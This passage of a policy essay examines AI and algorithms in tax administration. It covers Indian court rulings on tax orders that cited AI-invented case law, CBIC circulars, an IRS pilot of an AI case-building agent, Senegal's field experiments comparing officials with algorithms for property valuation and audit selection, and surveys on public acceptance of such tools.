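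The court quashed the cancellation and the appeal proceedings that followed it. It also directed the state's tax authorities to follow existing instructions on AI strictly, and warned that officers could face contempt proceedings. The headline of LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) describes the directions as strict verification and human oversight. The personal threat gives officers a reason to look up each case, but it may also encourage them to hide their use of AI.

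Cancellation is severe because a business without a registration cannot lawfully charge GST, and its customers lose the credit they would normally get for the tax. Faiz Enterprise went without a registration for about eight months. An appellate authority issued an order in May 2026, which the business also challenged, so the authority had presumably upheld the cancellation. If so, a second official considered the case without dealing with the false citations.

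A customs case shows that even judges can miss fake citations. In October 2025 a customs official in Surat imposed a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya for declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown. The Gujarat High Court dismissed Gadiya's appeal in January 2026. On 2 September 2026 the Supreme Court looked up the cited authorities itself. According to Justice Datta's order in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* (2026), some did not exist or had fake citations, and others did not support the point. The court set the penalty aside without examining whether Gadiya had misdeclared the diamonds. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside ₹425-Crore Penalty* (2026) quotes the court's remark that AI may serve as training wheels, but that "entrusting it with the pilot's seat would be both imprudent and dangerous".

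### How far the rulings go

Under all the rulings, an official may not adopt AI output without checking it, but the rulings differ on whether an official may use AI at all. Read literally, SRO India forbids officers to prepare GST notices with an AI tool, because no statute allows it. The Gujarat directions imply that officers may use AI if they follow the instructions, and the Supreme Court's remark about training wheels is also compatible with its use. A narrower reading of SRO India is more convincing, because GST officers do not need a specific statute for every word processor or search engine, and the defect in the Amritsar notice was that the officer relied on the tool instead of examining the case.

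In KMG Wires and SRO India, the authority could start again, so the taxpayers gained time and perhaps a better hearing, but not necessarily a lower bill. The best justification for cancelling an order over an invented citation, even though the business may owe the tax, is that the citation was part of the reasons for the order. Marhabba Overseas could not properly contest the rejection of its complaint when the ruling cited against it had nothing to do with that complaint. Cancelling a whole order would be harder to defend if an officer had added one false citation but the order otherwise rested on sound evidence.

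These cases do not show how often officers rely on AI in this way. They reached the courts because the taxpayers could pay lawyers to look up every citation, or because an officer forgot to delete a few lines. A shopkeeper facing a demand for 20,000 rupees is unlikely to pay for such a check. Invented rulings should become rarer as models improve and authorities connect them to databases of real judgments. Officers could still sign drafts without reading them, but the text would be less likely to show it.

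The cases also provide little evidence against full automation by fixed rules, because a rule-based system that calculated interest on late GST would not invent a Supreme Court ruling. They weaken the claim that an official's signature is a safeguard, since an official had signed in each case. Someone with an interest in finding the errors caught them by reading the document closely.

### The circulars of October 2026

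On 26 October 2026 the Central Board of Indirect Taxes and Customs, which oversees the central GST officers, issued eight circulars. Circular 258, on notices, orders and appeals, sets standards that would have helped in several of these cases. It requires a notice to state the facts, the evidence, the legal provisions and the exact amount, with a separate figure for each year, according to Business Standard's *GST officers told to split multi-yr tax notices, substantiate fraud claims* (2026). An order must answer the taxpayer's points and explain why the officer accepted or rejected them, and writing "reply has been considered" is not enough. Hearings should be meaningful, and the board encourages officers to hold them by video.

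The board acted because some GST orders were vague or ignored taxpayers' evidence and arguments. Dey (2026), in *CBIC issues GST clarifications to curb disputes, tighten adjudication*, reports that it told officers to examine each case independently and explain their findings. That instruction is close to the rule the court applied in SRO India.

These requirements govern what an order contains, whichever tools the officer used to write it. The parts of Circular 258 reported in the press neither permit nor prohibit the use of AI. But Verma (2026), in *Algorithmic Justice In Tax Administration*, connects the board's action of 26 October with AI in GST adjudication and the confidentiality of taxpayers' data, so the board may have addressed AI on the same day.

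The circular's rule on fraud matters most for automated checks. Penalties under the fraud provisions range from 15% to 100% of the tax. Daily Pioneer's *Intent to evade tax mandatory before invoking fraud rules* (2026) explains that officers may not use these provisions merely because tax is unpaid or two records differ. They need specific evidence of intent to evade and must set it out in the notice.

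Suppose the textile trader owes 90,000 rupees on the missing sales. A language model can easily write that she "wilfully suppressed" her turnover based on the difference between the two records, and that claim could double her bill to 180,000 rupees. Under the circular, the officer would need further evidence, such as a second set of invoices or a message asking a customer to pay in cash. The American program that infers intentional disregard from an unanswered letter would not meet this requirement.

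The requirement to give reasons is less effective against generated text. When an order contains only the phrase "reply has been considered", readers can at least see that the officer wrote nothing about the reply. A chatbot can replace that phrase with three fluent paragraphs rejecting each of the trader's arguments, and the order would look as the board wants even if the officer had never read her reply. Another limitation is that the circular comes from the central board, while state officers handled SRO India and Faiz Enterprise. States usually adopt the board's circulars, but they have to do so themselves.

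### Refunds that no officer examines

The board is moving in the opposite direction on refunds. Its chairman, Vivek Chaturvedi, told a business conference on 18 November 2026 that nearly 90% of low-risk refund claims are now processed automatically, according to Free Press Journal's *GST Reforms 2026 CBIC Announces 'Trust First, Verify Later' Approach, Faster Refunds* (2026). The slogan in the title suggests that the board pays claims first and checks them afterwards.

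Chaturvedi's figure covers only claims already classed as low-risk. If half of all claims were in that class, for example, 45% of all claims would go through automatically. The figure also does not measure how many of the payments were wrong.

A new GST registration can be approved without an official's decision. An officer generally has seven working days to process an application if the applicant has proved their identity through Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and thirty days if the application needs a physical check. If the officer does nothing in that time, the law treats the registration as approved, as Prokerala's *CBDT issues eight circulars to clarify GST reforms rollout* (2026) explains. An official who cancels a registration, however, has to give proper reasons, as Faiz Enterprise found.

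### Should favourable decisions need less human attention?

In June 2026, an accountants' association in Surat proposed building on this difference by having AI process registrations, refunds, cancellations and routine checks, with accountable human oversight for adverse decisions, according to TaxGuru (2026). The proposal is sensible, but AI should process cancellations only when the business itself requests them.

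The main reason to treat favourable decisions differently is that a person who gets everything they asked for has nothing to contest. They need no hearing and would gain little from a statement of reasons. Having an official examine the claim first mainly protects the treasury, and it makes honest claimants wait.

Whether that protection is worth the wait depends on how many claims are false. Suppose the authority pays 90,000 low-risk claims automatically, at an average of 50,000 rupees each, and 1% are false. It loses 45 million rupees. If officers spent half an hour checking each claim, at 500 rupees an hour, the work would cost 22.5 million. If the checks delayed every payment by a month and businesses borrowed at 1% a month to cover the gap, the delay would cost them another 45 million. The checks would then cost 67.5 million rupees, more than the 45 million they could save. If 2% of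 the claims were false, the loss would be 90 million, and the checks would recover their cost if officers prevented three quarters of it. The authority could estimate the share of false claims by checking a random sample of those it has paid.

Favourable and adverse decisions are hard to separate when a claim is only partly granted. If a business claims 100,000 rupees and the software pays 80,000, the decision is adverse for the other 20,000. A decision should therefore count as favourable only if it grants the whole claim, as in the Finnish bill on objections.

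Paying some claims quickly also creates a slower queue for the rest. A business whose claim is not classed as low-risk has to wait for an officer, perhaps for months, even though nobody has refused the claim. The Dutch benefits model held back payments in this way. Software that can only approve claims can still harm the people it passes over, who need a deadline for a decision and a way to ask why they are waiting.

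A favourable decision does not always last. The Dutch tax administration also paid childcare benefit first and checked later, and the parents had spent the money by the time it demanded repayment. Paying an Indian exporter's refund first and verifying it later is fair only if the later check has a time limit and the authority does not treat an honest mistake as fraud. A demand for repayment is itself an adverse decision, so the exporter should still get a hearing even if the refund was automatic.

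Despite these complications, the distinction still holds for the payment itself. If software wrongly grants a claim in full, all taxpayers share the loss, and the authority can try to recover the money. If it wrongly refuses a claim, one business bears the loss and may close before anyone corrects the mistake.

### An AI agent that builds a case

In the United States, the IRS is trying to use AI earlier, before an official decides. In a speech on 13 November 2026, Jim Clifford, a senior IRS official responsible for the integrity of tax returns, described a pilot of an AI agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill, analyses a news report of the speech.

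Existing machine-learning models first flag unusual returns, and the IRS compares these with other data for signs of fraud or identity theft. The new tool would then organise correspondence with the taxpayer, read and summarise the pages the taxpayer sends back, and "build a case". When the case is ready for a decision, it would go to an employee. Clifford said that judgments stay with a person and gave no date for wider use.

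Thornhill imagines a woman whose tax return the IRS is holding for an identity check. She replies that she has moved, and encloses a letter from her employer, her lease and a utility bill. The tool summarises her reply as "address documents provided". An IRS employee with a long queue reads the summary and keeps the hold. The woman cannot tell whether the IRS employee saw the letter from her employer.

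This failure would be harder to discover than the Indian ones. Anyone with access to a law library can look up a false citation in an order, but a taxpayer who never sees the summary cannot notice that a page is missing from it. The employee would notice only by opening the original reply. If the tool's task is to assemble evidence of fraud, it may also give too little weight to innocent explanations, though "build a case" may only mean putting a file together.

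The pilot could still improve on current practice. An employee who has to find one relevant letter among 60 scanned pages may miss it too, and a good summary with links to each page would help. Clifford mentioned an accuracy of 99%, but the report does not explain what this measures. If it means that 99% of summaries are complete, the summaries of 2,000 out of 200,000 replies would leave something out. The figure might instead measure only how well the tool sorts documents by type, in which case it would not measure omissions at all.

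The report also leaves open whether the employee gets the original pages and whether the IRS tells taxpayers about the tool. These details could affect other safeguards. Under US rules, for example, a supervisor's duty to approve a penalty can depend on whether an employee has considered the taxpayer's reply.

### Proof that an official really decided

A court needs to know whether the official had the evidence, looked at it and could have reached a different result. Records can show this, although they cannot prove what the official was thinking. The issue will soon affect many more people in India, where the government plans to introduce faceless GST assessments for nearly 7 million taxpayers from April 2027, according to Business Today's *GST faceless assessment from April 2027* (2026). Tax experts have asked for transparent hearings. A trader who never meets the officer will have only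 the documents as evidence that an officer was involved.

The authority should first keep everything exchanged between the official and the program, including the instructions, the documents supplied, and the first draft or summary, along with a record of the software version. In SRO India, the final notice could look the same whether the officer had described the company's accounts and asked for clear wording or had asked the program to find an allegation, but these records would have shown which had happened.

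The authority should also record what the official did with the file.

| Record | What it can show | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which original documents the official opened, and when | Whether the official could have known the facts | An open document may be an unread one |
| A short finding written before the official sees the AI draft | That the official reached a view independently | The official may write the same finding every time |
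| Changes between the draft and the final order | Whether the official corrected the program | A good draft may need no changes |
| The passage relied on in each cited ruling | That the ruling exists and supports the point | It does not show that the facts are right |

The early finding is probably the most valuable of these. For the textile trader, it might read: "Delivery papers show that goods worth 300,000 rupees came back. There is no proof for the other 200,000." This takes a minute to write, and an official cannot easily write it without looking at the papers. If a program then drafts the order, a court can compare the two. A finding written after the official has read a persuasive draft is weaker evidence because of automation bias.

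Software can check whether a cited ruling exists, and an authority has no excuse for skipping this check. But the Supreme Court ruling in Marhabba Overseas would have passed it once someone had corrected the page number, so a person still has to read the passage to see whether it concerns the same problem.

The taxpayer can check a summary better than anyone. If the IRS sent the woman in Thornhill's example the summary before deciding, she would see at once that it did not mention her employer's letter. The authority can hardly have a reason to hide a summary of her own reply from her, though in a fraud case it might have to withhold its suspicions. Sending the summary would take little more than another letter or message, and her check would work even if the official were careless.

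Recording every click would be excessive for small cases, and officials who know they are being timed may leave documents open to look diligent. A tax authority could automatically log the basic steps in every case and ask for a written finding only when the amount is large, the facts are disputed or the decision alleges fraud.

Records also help only if the authority faces consequences for not having them. A taxpayer cannot prove that an official inside the tax office failed to read a file. If the authority claims that an official decided, and the taxpayer gives good reason to doubt it, the authority should have to produce the records. If it has none, the court should treat the decision as made by the program and ask whether the law allowed that.

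## Senegal: field experiments comparing officials with algorithms

In the Indian cases, the courts asked whether an official had really made the decision, not whether an official would have decided more accurately than a program. Court cases are also a poor guide to accuracy, because they mostly concern decisions that went wrong. Experiments are better evidence because they give similar cases to officials and an algorithm. Senegal's tax administration has taken part in two, with opposite results. A formula valued homes in Dakar, the capital, much more accurately than officials did, but inspectors were better than an algorithm at choosing which companies to audit.

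### Valuing homes in Dakar

Property owners in Senegal pay an annual tax on the rent their property earns or could earn. The rate is 8.6%, but owners who live in their home pay 3.6% on the first 1.5 million CFA francs (about 2,700 dollars) of its yearly rental value.

That value is hard to determine because most tenancies are informal and owners rarely report sales to the administration. Officials therefore visited properties, asked the occupants about the rent and used their own judgement. They worked on paper and covered only about a dozen properties a year, according to Knebelmann in *Adopting an algorithm improves tax equity when bureaucrats undervalue the wealth*.

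Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, compared this method with a formula during the country's first digital property census. They randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with over 41,600 properties, into two groups of 47. In the first group, officials set the values themselves. In the second, officials entered 18 features visible from outside, such as the type of fence and the quality of the doors. A formula then calculated the value from these features, the location and the built area, which the researchers measured on satellite images. The officials could not see the result, so they could not adjust it.

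The researchers also tested a simpler formula on the second group. It used nothing the officials had entered, and all its data were remote except the number of floors, which came from professional valuers. Satellite images can show a building's height, but the administration had not yet processed the ones it had. A version of the formula without height gave the same main results.

Both formulas have the same basic form:

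log(value) = constant + *b* × log(built area) + floors + features + neighbourhood

The remote version leaves out the features. The researchers estimated the weights from 4,916 valuations by licensed property valuers, so the model is learned, but it is simple and anyone can read its weights. In one version, *b* is 0.52, so a home with 10% more built area is valued about 5% higher if everything else is the same.

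To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the results with professional valuations of 2,289 properties in the 94 neighbourhoods. Ideally, the government would send professional valuers to every home, but their daily fee is ten times what it pays the officials.

### How far each method was from the market value

The officials' values were wrong by about 8.5 million francs on average. The average error was 4.7 million francs for the formula with officials' data, 45% lower, and about 3.7 million for the remote formula, 56% lower. Expensive properties account for much of these averages. The median property had a rental value of 5.6 million francs a year.

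The officials mostly set values too low, and they undervalued expensive properties the most. This lowered the effective tax rate, which is the tax on the recorded value divided by the property's market value.

| Median effective tax rate | Cheapest fifth | Most valuable fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Tax code applied to professional valuations | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Officials' judgement | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Formula with officials' data | 6.7% | 5.2% |
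| Formula with remote data | 5.4% | 6.6% |

Under the officials' judgement, owners of the most valuable properties paid a lower rate than owners of the cheapest ones. The law would require about 2.6 million francs in tax on a villa with a rental value of 30 million francs a year. At the median rates in the table, the owner would owe 510,000 francs under the officials' judgement and almost 2 million under the remote formula.

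Owners of similar properties also received very different bills. The effective tax rate differed from its median by an average of 143% of the median when officials set the values, 60% when the formula used their data, and 46% under the remote formula. The identity of the visiting official explained 34% of the variation in the size of the errors when officials set the values, but 9% when they only filled in the features. This is unusually direct evidence for supporters of automation, who often argue that a taxpayer's bill should not depend on who handles the file.

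The researchers used professional valuations both to build the formulas and to judge them, so the formulas may have done well only because they reproduced the valuers' judgments. Only one valuer assessed each property, and only from outside. But the valuations correlated fairly well (0.74) with the rents that officials recorded for fully rented properties. The results also hardly changed when the researchers tested the formulas only on properties they had not used to build them. Formulas built from rents and values that owners and tenants reported in surveys still seemed to do better than officials, although the advantage was smaller and less certain.

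In tests on properties not used to fit the formulas, about 38% of the formulas' values were still more than 30% away from the professional valuation, even with accurate data on the properties' features. The experiment therefore supports using a formula instead of these officials, but it does not show that any particular owner's bill is right.

### Why the officials' data made the formula worse

The full formula uses more information than the remote formula. In the researchers' own tests, with features recorded by professional valuers, it explained 90% of the variation in values, compared with 86% for the remote formula. But when officials entered the features, the full formula did worse.

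The cause was wrong entries. The most damaging errors were in the type of exterior wall cladding, which had six categories that are hard to tell apart without technical knowledge. When officials rather than valuers supplied the features, the average error grew by 1.9 million francs. Even correct entries for the 18 features added only a little information, so the mistakes easily outweighed the benefit.

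This result bears on the idea that involving an official makes an automated decision safer. The officials in Dakar only supplied data to the formula, and they did so less reliably than a satellite. They could not overrule the formula or consider the owner's circumstances. Nobody in the experiment could review a finished valuation and correct it, so the result provides little evidence about officials who have that power.

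### What the officials did not know

The evidence suggests that officials undervalued expensive villas because they didn't know what the villas were worth, rather than because of corruption. The researchers showed officials photographs of two properties and asked them to estimate the monthly rent. Nobody could gain from a low answer, yet on average they valued the expensive property at 31% of its market value. In the field, they also undervalued expensive properties whether or not they had met the owner.

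The 268 officials were temporary employees with four days of training. Those who rented their homes paid an average rent in the bottom 5% of the market, so few of them had much experience of expensive housing.

The officials also let sympathy affect their estimates. In the photograph exercise, the researchers told half of them that the owner was retired and the other half that he had a job. The first group gave values about 31% lower for the same picture. People in Dakar tend to regard retirees as vulnerable, but the researchers' survey found that retired owners had neither lower incomes nor cheaper homes. Parliament can give pensioners a discount through tax law if it wants to, whereas an official who quietly lowers values gives one only to the pensioners he or she visits.

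The researchers gave half the officials a sheet with key figures on property values in Dakar, but it did not improve their estimates, and neither did experience in the field. Choosing better officials would help somewhat, since the formula with officials' data was no longer clearly more accurate than officials' own estimates once the researchers excluded the worst 39% of officials. The worst officials are hard to identify in advance, although officials with at least three years of higher education did better. Longer training or professional valuers might produce a different result, but would cost much more.

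### The cheapest homes

The officials' one advantage was that they were less likely to overvalue cheap homes. In the cheapest fifth of homes, their median valuation was 83% of market value, compared with 123% and 124% for the two formulas. A formula gives a typical value for the neighbourhood and built area, so it tends to overvalue a home with faults that are missing from the data, such as damp rooms. An official who talks to the owner or learns what a tenant pays can take account of these faults. When officials had met the owner or the home was rented, they came much closer to the formulas' accuracy on cheap homes, but this information hardly helped with expensive ones.

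Even for the cheapest fifth of properties, the formulas had smaller errors on average. Suppose three homes each have a rental value of 1 million francs. Officials value them at 300,000, 830,000 and 1.7 million francs, and a formula values them at 1.15, 1.24 and 1.35 million. The officials' average error is about 520,000 francs, about twice the formula's. But the formula overvalues all three homes, while the officials overvalue only one.

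Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to overcharge a poor owner than to undercharge one. At the median rates, the owner of a home with a rental value of 1 million francs should pay about 44,000 francs in tax. The remote formula would charge 54,000, and the formula with officials' data 67,000. The remote formula's overcharge of 10,000 francs, about 18 dollars, is modest, but it falls on the people least able to afford it, and the state can avoid it.

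Knebelmann and colleagues therefore suggest that a government worried about overcharging could let officials value the cheapest fifth of homes and use the remote formula for the rest. The formula would have to predict which homes belong in that fifth and would miss about 17% of them, so owners of the missed homes would need another way to reach an official. Similar homes at the bottom of the market would also be treated unequally again. The government might avoid this by using the formula for everyone and sending an official to any owner of a cheap home who disputes the value, but this would protect only owners who complain.

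### Choosing which companies to audit

The other experiment was about choosing which companies to audit. Like Germany's risk filter, the algorithm selected cases for officials to examine and did not determine what anyone owed.

*How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment on selecting firms for tax audits in Senegal. Inspectors chose all the audits until 2018, then about half, with most of the rest selected by risk score. The programme included full audits, in which a team visits the company, and desk audits, in which one inspector examines its tax returns from the office. The researchers also selected a small share of the desk audits at random. The 2019 programme alone covered 1,298 firms.

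The score was based on two kinds of warning sign. The first was a discrepancy between a company's tax return and other records. For example, a cloth importer might declare sales of 120 million francs although customs records show imports worth 200 million. The second was an anomaly compared with similar companies, such as a restaurant with a profit margin of 2% when others nearby earn 10%. The researchers gave discrepancies more weight because an anomaly is weaker evidence: the restaurant may just have had a bad year. They added up each company's points over four years and selected the companies with the highest scores in each tax office.

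The researchers set these weights by judgement instead of training a model. They wanted inspectors to understand why the score had picked a company, and the administration had few digital records of past audits to train one on. They gave inspectors a note on the indicators and presented the method at a workshop.

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that tax inspectors chose audits better than an algorithm did. Audits chosen by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those chosen by inspectors, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. They also did not reduce corruption.

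The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. The 2022 version, based on incomplete results, found no clear difference in the amounts detected. In a 2024 abstract, Brockmeyer also reported similar amounts, and added that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. The 2025 paper exists in two versions. In the one published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall at 89% and the gap in completed audits at 18 points, while the World Bank version has 47% and 17 points. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who checked *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* for the World Bank, reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper. The calculations are therefore sound, but an estimate that differs so much between versions probably depends heavily on how the researchers measure evasion and treat incomplete audits.

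### Inspectors could ignore the algorithm's choices

The inspectors knew which cases they had not chosen, because their lists marked these as "New methods". Their superiors told them to work through all the cases in a set order, but the researchers could not enforce this, and inspectors could put the cases they had chosen first. They had no financial reason to put equal effort into the others.

The experiment therefore tested both the algorithm and the inspectors' willingness to follow it. Suppose inspectors carry out 60 of every 100 audits they choose and 43 of every 100 that the algorithm chooses. If each completed audit finds the same amount, the algorithm's list will produce 28% less. The actual shortfall was 47%, so if that figure includes audits that never took place, they could explain some of it but probably not all.

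Inspectors may have had good reasons to skip some cases. They preferred large companies, and the companies they chose declared sales about 50% higher on average than those the algorithm chose. The algorithm treated unexpectedly low sales as a warning sign, so it selected smaller firms. Even if large and small companies evade the same share of their tax, auditing a large one brings in more money.

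A tax authority should want its audits to enforce the law equally as well as raise money. If inspectors nearly always choose large companies, small ones can evade tax with little risk, a problem that worried German constitutional lawyers. But the early results do not suggest that the algorithm chose more fairly. Among audits that inspectors started, those chosen by the algorithm were five percentage points less likely to lead to a demand for payment, so the algorithm also exposed slightly more companies to an audit that found nothing.

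The researchers also tested decision support by giving inspectors, for some desk audits, either a spreadsheet that combined all the data on the company or a list of its three main warning signs. In the early results, neither improved what the audits found. This suggests that the inspectors' main problem was not a lack of convenient access to data the administration already held.

### Why the results differed

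The researchers in Dakar had reliable data for their formula because they paid valuers to assess a representative sample of properties. They therefore knew roughly what properties were worth, including homes that officials had never visited. Comparable data on tax evasion are harder to get. An administration learns how much a company evaded only by auditing it, and inspectors chose which companies to audit in the past. A model trained on those audits would have little information about the kinds of company that inspectors usually ignored. Random audits would gradually solve this problem, but inspectors would have to spend time on many companies with nothing to hide.

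The officials also differed in skill. In Dakar, temporary workers estimated the rent of villas unlike any home they had lived in, while the audit inspectors were experienced staff who usually specialised in a sector or an area. An inspector who has audited ten building firms may know which suppliers issue false invoices, even if no database contains this. The comparison in Dakar would have been much closer if professional valuers had estimated the rents, since the formula was meant to imitate their valuations cheaply.

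The available data suited valuing property much better than detecting tax evasion. Location and built area explain most of the differences in property values, and satellites can measure buildings without their owners' cooperation. Taxpayers try to hide undeclared cash sales, however, and the best evidence of evasion is a record from someone else. The administration had such records for only about 28% of companies. In the early results, the risk score was better than inspectors at finding evasion among companies with outside records and worse among those without.

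Bachas and colleagues estimate that even machine learning would have raised detected evasion in Senegal only moderately, so a more advanced algorithm would not have closed the gap. Machine learning may do better where a tax authority has good records. The IGC, a research centre on economic growth in developing countries, cites a study in Italy in which replacing the least productive 10% of audits with ones chosen by a trained algorithm raised detected evasion by 38%. An authority could therefore gain from an algorithm without letting it choose half the audits, if it can tell which of its own selections are likely to find little evasion.

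The two experiments also gave officials different powers. In Dakar, officials could not change the formula's value, so that step was close to fully automated. In the audit programme, the algorithm only proposed cases, and inspectors could quietly drop them. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from how the administration used each algorithm.

Neither experiment gives much support to the common argument that automation reduces corruption. The audit algorithm did not reduce it, and in Dakar collusion does not seem to have caused the low values. An algorithm might still help where officials often sell low assessments.

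### Reasons, hearings and appeals

Both experiments measured how well officials and algorithms performed before the taxpayer had a chance to respond. They did not vary the hearing, the appeal or the reasons given to taxpayers, so they cannot show whether software could take over those parts of the procedure.

Officials carried out the audits in the programme, however the administration had selected the companies. After finding a problem, the inspector sends a first notice, and the company has 30 days to answer. A company that does not answer is legally deemed to agree. If it does answer, the inspector has 60 days to consider the answer and confirm or change the result. The company must pay within ten working days of the payment order, but it can appeal to the finance minister or a court, which may suspend payment. Even if an algorithm chose companies perfectly, an inspector would still have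 to decide whether the cloth importer had sold the missing cloth or still had it in a warehouse.

The property experiment came closer to testing a complete decision, because owners in one group of neighbourhoods received bills based on the officials' values, while owners in the other received bills based on the remote formula. Visits to the tax office, complaints and appeals involved only about 4% of properties. The rate was 1.3 percentage points higher where the formula had set the values, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the size of the bill.

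The low number of complaints is weak evidence that the bills were right. Only about a quarter of owners paid, and owners who do not intend to pay have little reason to appeal. Bills totalled 13.8 billion francs under the remote formula, compared with 8 billion under the officials' judgement, but payments were only 15% higher. If the administration began enforcing the tax strictly, many more owners might dispute their valuations.

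Owners could probably find some of the formula's mistakes if they saw the data behind it, as Dutch homeowners have a right to do. If the satellite measurement gives a house 200 square metres of built area when it has 160, a weight of 0.52 makes its value about 12% too high. The owner can discover this with a tape measure, but only if the bill states the area. The administration could test this cheaply by printing the area and number of floors on half the bills and comparing how many corrections owners submit in each group. It could also send officials to a sample of disputed homes to see whether a visit improves the value, since the experiment shows only that these officials did badly when they valued homes from scratch.

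Some of a property's faults will never appear in the formula's data. Knebelmann and colleagues mention that Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that an individual inspection can override a value the administration calculated by formula, because the formula had not taken enough account of the particular property. This lets an authority value properties in bulk and still correct the ones for which a typical value is wrong.

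### Do taxpayers accept algorithms?

The researchers in Dakar also explained both methods to nearly 4,000 property owners and asked which they preferred. About half (50.3%) chose the formula for the region as a whole, and 44.5% chose it for their own property. Only 37% of owners whose properties were in the least valuable fifth wanted the formula for their own property, compared with 58% of those in the most valuable fifth.

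The preference for the formula among owners of valuable properties is surprising, because they would pay much more under it. Many of them may not have known this. Of the reasons the survey asked about, the belief that the formula would produce the lowest bill was most closely linked to preferring it. Some of this support could therefore disappear when owners receive their first accurate bills. Owners of cheap homes had a good reason to prefer officials, since the formulas tended to overvalue their homes.

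In a further test, each owner considered an imaginary tax bill for the next year. Halving the amount raised the share willing to pay by 10 percentage points. Saying that a formula rather than an official had set the value made no clear difference. The researchers then told owners that officials often give similar homes different bills and that the formula usually gives them the same one. After this, willingness to pay was about 3 points higher for bills set by the formula, though the evidence for this is weak. The researchers did not tell owners that the formula often overvalues cheap homes, which might have had the opposite effect.

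People's opinions of AI in government also depend on what they hear about it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Some described people doing the work, as they do now. Others described AI doing routine tasks and listed its benefits, and some of these added a paragraph about a risk.

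When people read only about the benefits of AI, their trust in government rose from 3.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, but their sense of losing control over government decisions also rose, from 4.1 to about 4.5. When the description also warned that AI decisions might be hard to challenge, that sense rose to 5.4, and trust fell below its level among people who read descriptions without AI. Warnings that AI was hard to understand, or that government would become dependent on it, had similar effects. At least 65% of the people who read any of these warnings wanted the state to use less AI.

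The results for tax were much like those for welfare and bail. However, the experiment put AI at a disadvantage because the descriptions of current practice included no warning about officials' faults. Readers might also have lost trust in officials if they had learned that an official's valuations could be wrong by millions of francs, or that benefit officials had lost parents' documents.

In *Survey experiment*, Decuypere and Van de Vijver (2023) of the University of Antwerp studied how people judge the selection of tax returns for fraud checks. They told people that the tax administration would select 100 returns, with AI choosing 20, 50 or 80 and officials choosing the rest. In the larger of their two studies, with 2,366 respondents, people considered the procedure less biased when AI chose more of the returns (the average rating rose from 4.4 to 4.8 out of 7). They also considered it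 more consistent, but not fairer overall. On average they preferred an equal split between AI and officials, though their preferences varied widely.

The Antwerp study also varied whether the administration disclosed what data the AI used and whether it explained why it disclosed or withheld this information. Neither clearly affected how fair people considered the procedure. This seems to conflict with the British result, in which a warning about opaque AI reduced trust. But the British warning was more alarming and concerned AI that carried out government tasks, while the Antwerp respondents judged how an authority chooses whom to check. People may care less about secrecy at that stage, or accept it as a way to catch fraudsters.

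All three surveys used imaginary cases. Someone who rates a procedure at 4.8 may feel differently when it leads to a demand that they pay back taxes.

### Acceptance does not make a decision lawful

Public opinion can support a practice that breaks the law. The owners of Dakar's most valuable properties probably had few complaints about officials who charged them 1.7% instead of 8.6%, but the low rate violated the tax code and was unfair to everyone who paid the proper amount. The Antwerp respondents did not seem to mind if an authority kept its data secret, but a European tax authority must still give the reasons for an assessment. If a country has no law authorising automated decisions about individuals, a favourable survey cannot satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR.

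An accurate valuation that triples an owner's bill may be very unpopular even if it is lawful and well explained. The Dakar results on bill size suggest that the owner's objection may have nothing to do with the algorithm. If the authority responded by returning to officials' estimates, it would please the owner by collecting less tax than the law requires.

Acceptance still matters to a tax authority, especially when three quarters of owners do not pay. The British result suggests that an effective right to challenge a decision may matter for trust as well as legality, provided people know they have it. But majority support does not prove that a method is proportionate. Even if most owners in Dakar came to favour the formula, it would still overcharge some of the poorest, who would need a way to have their bills corrected.
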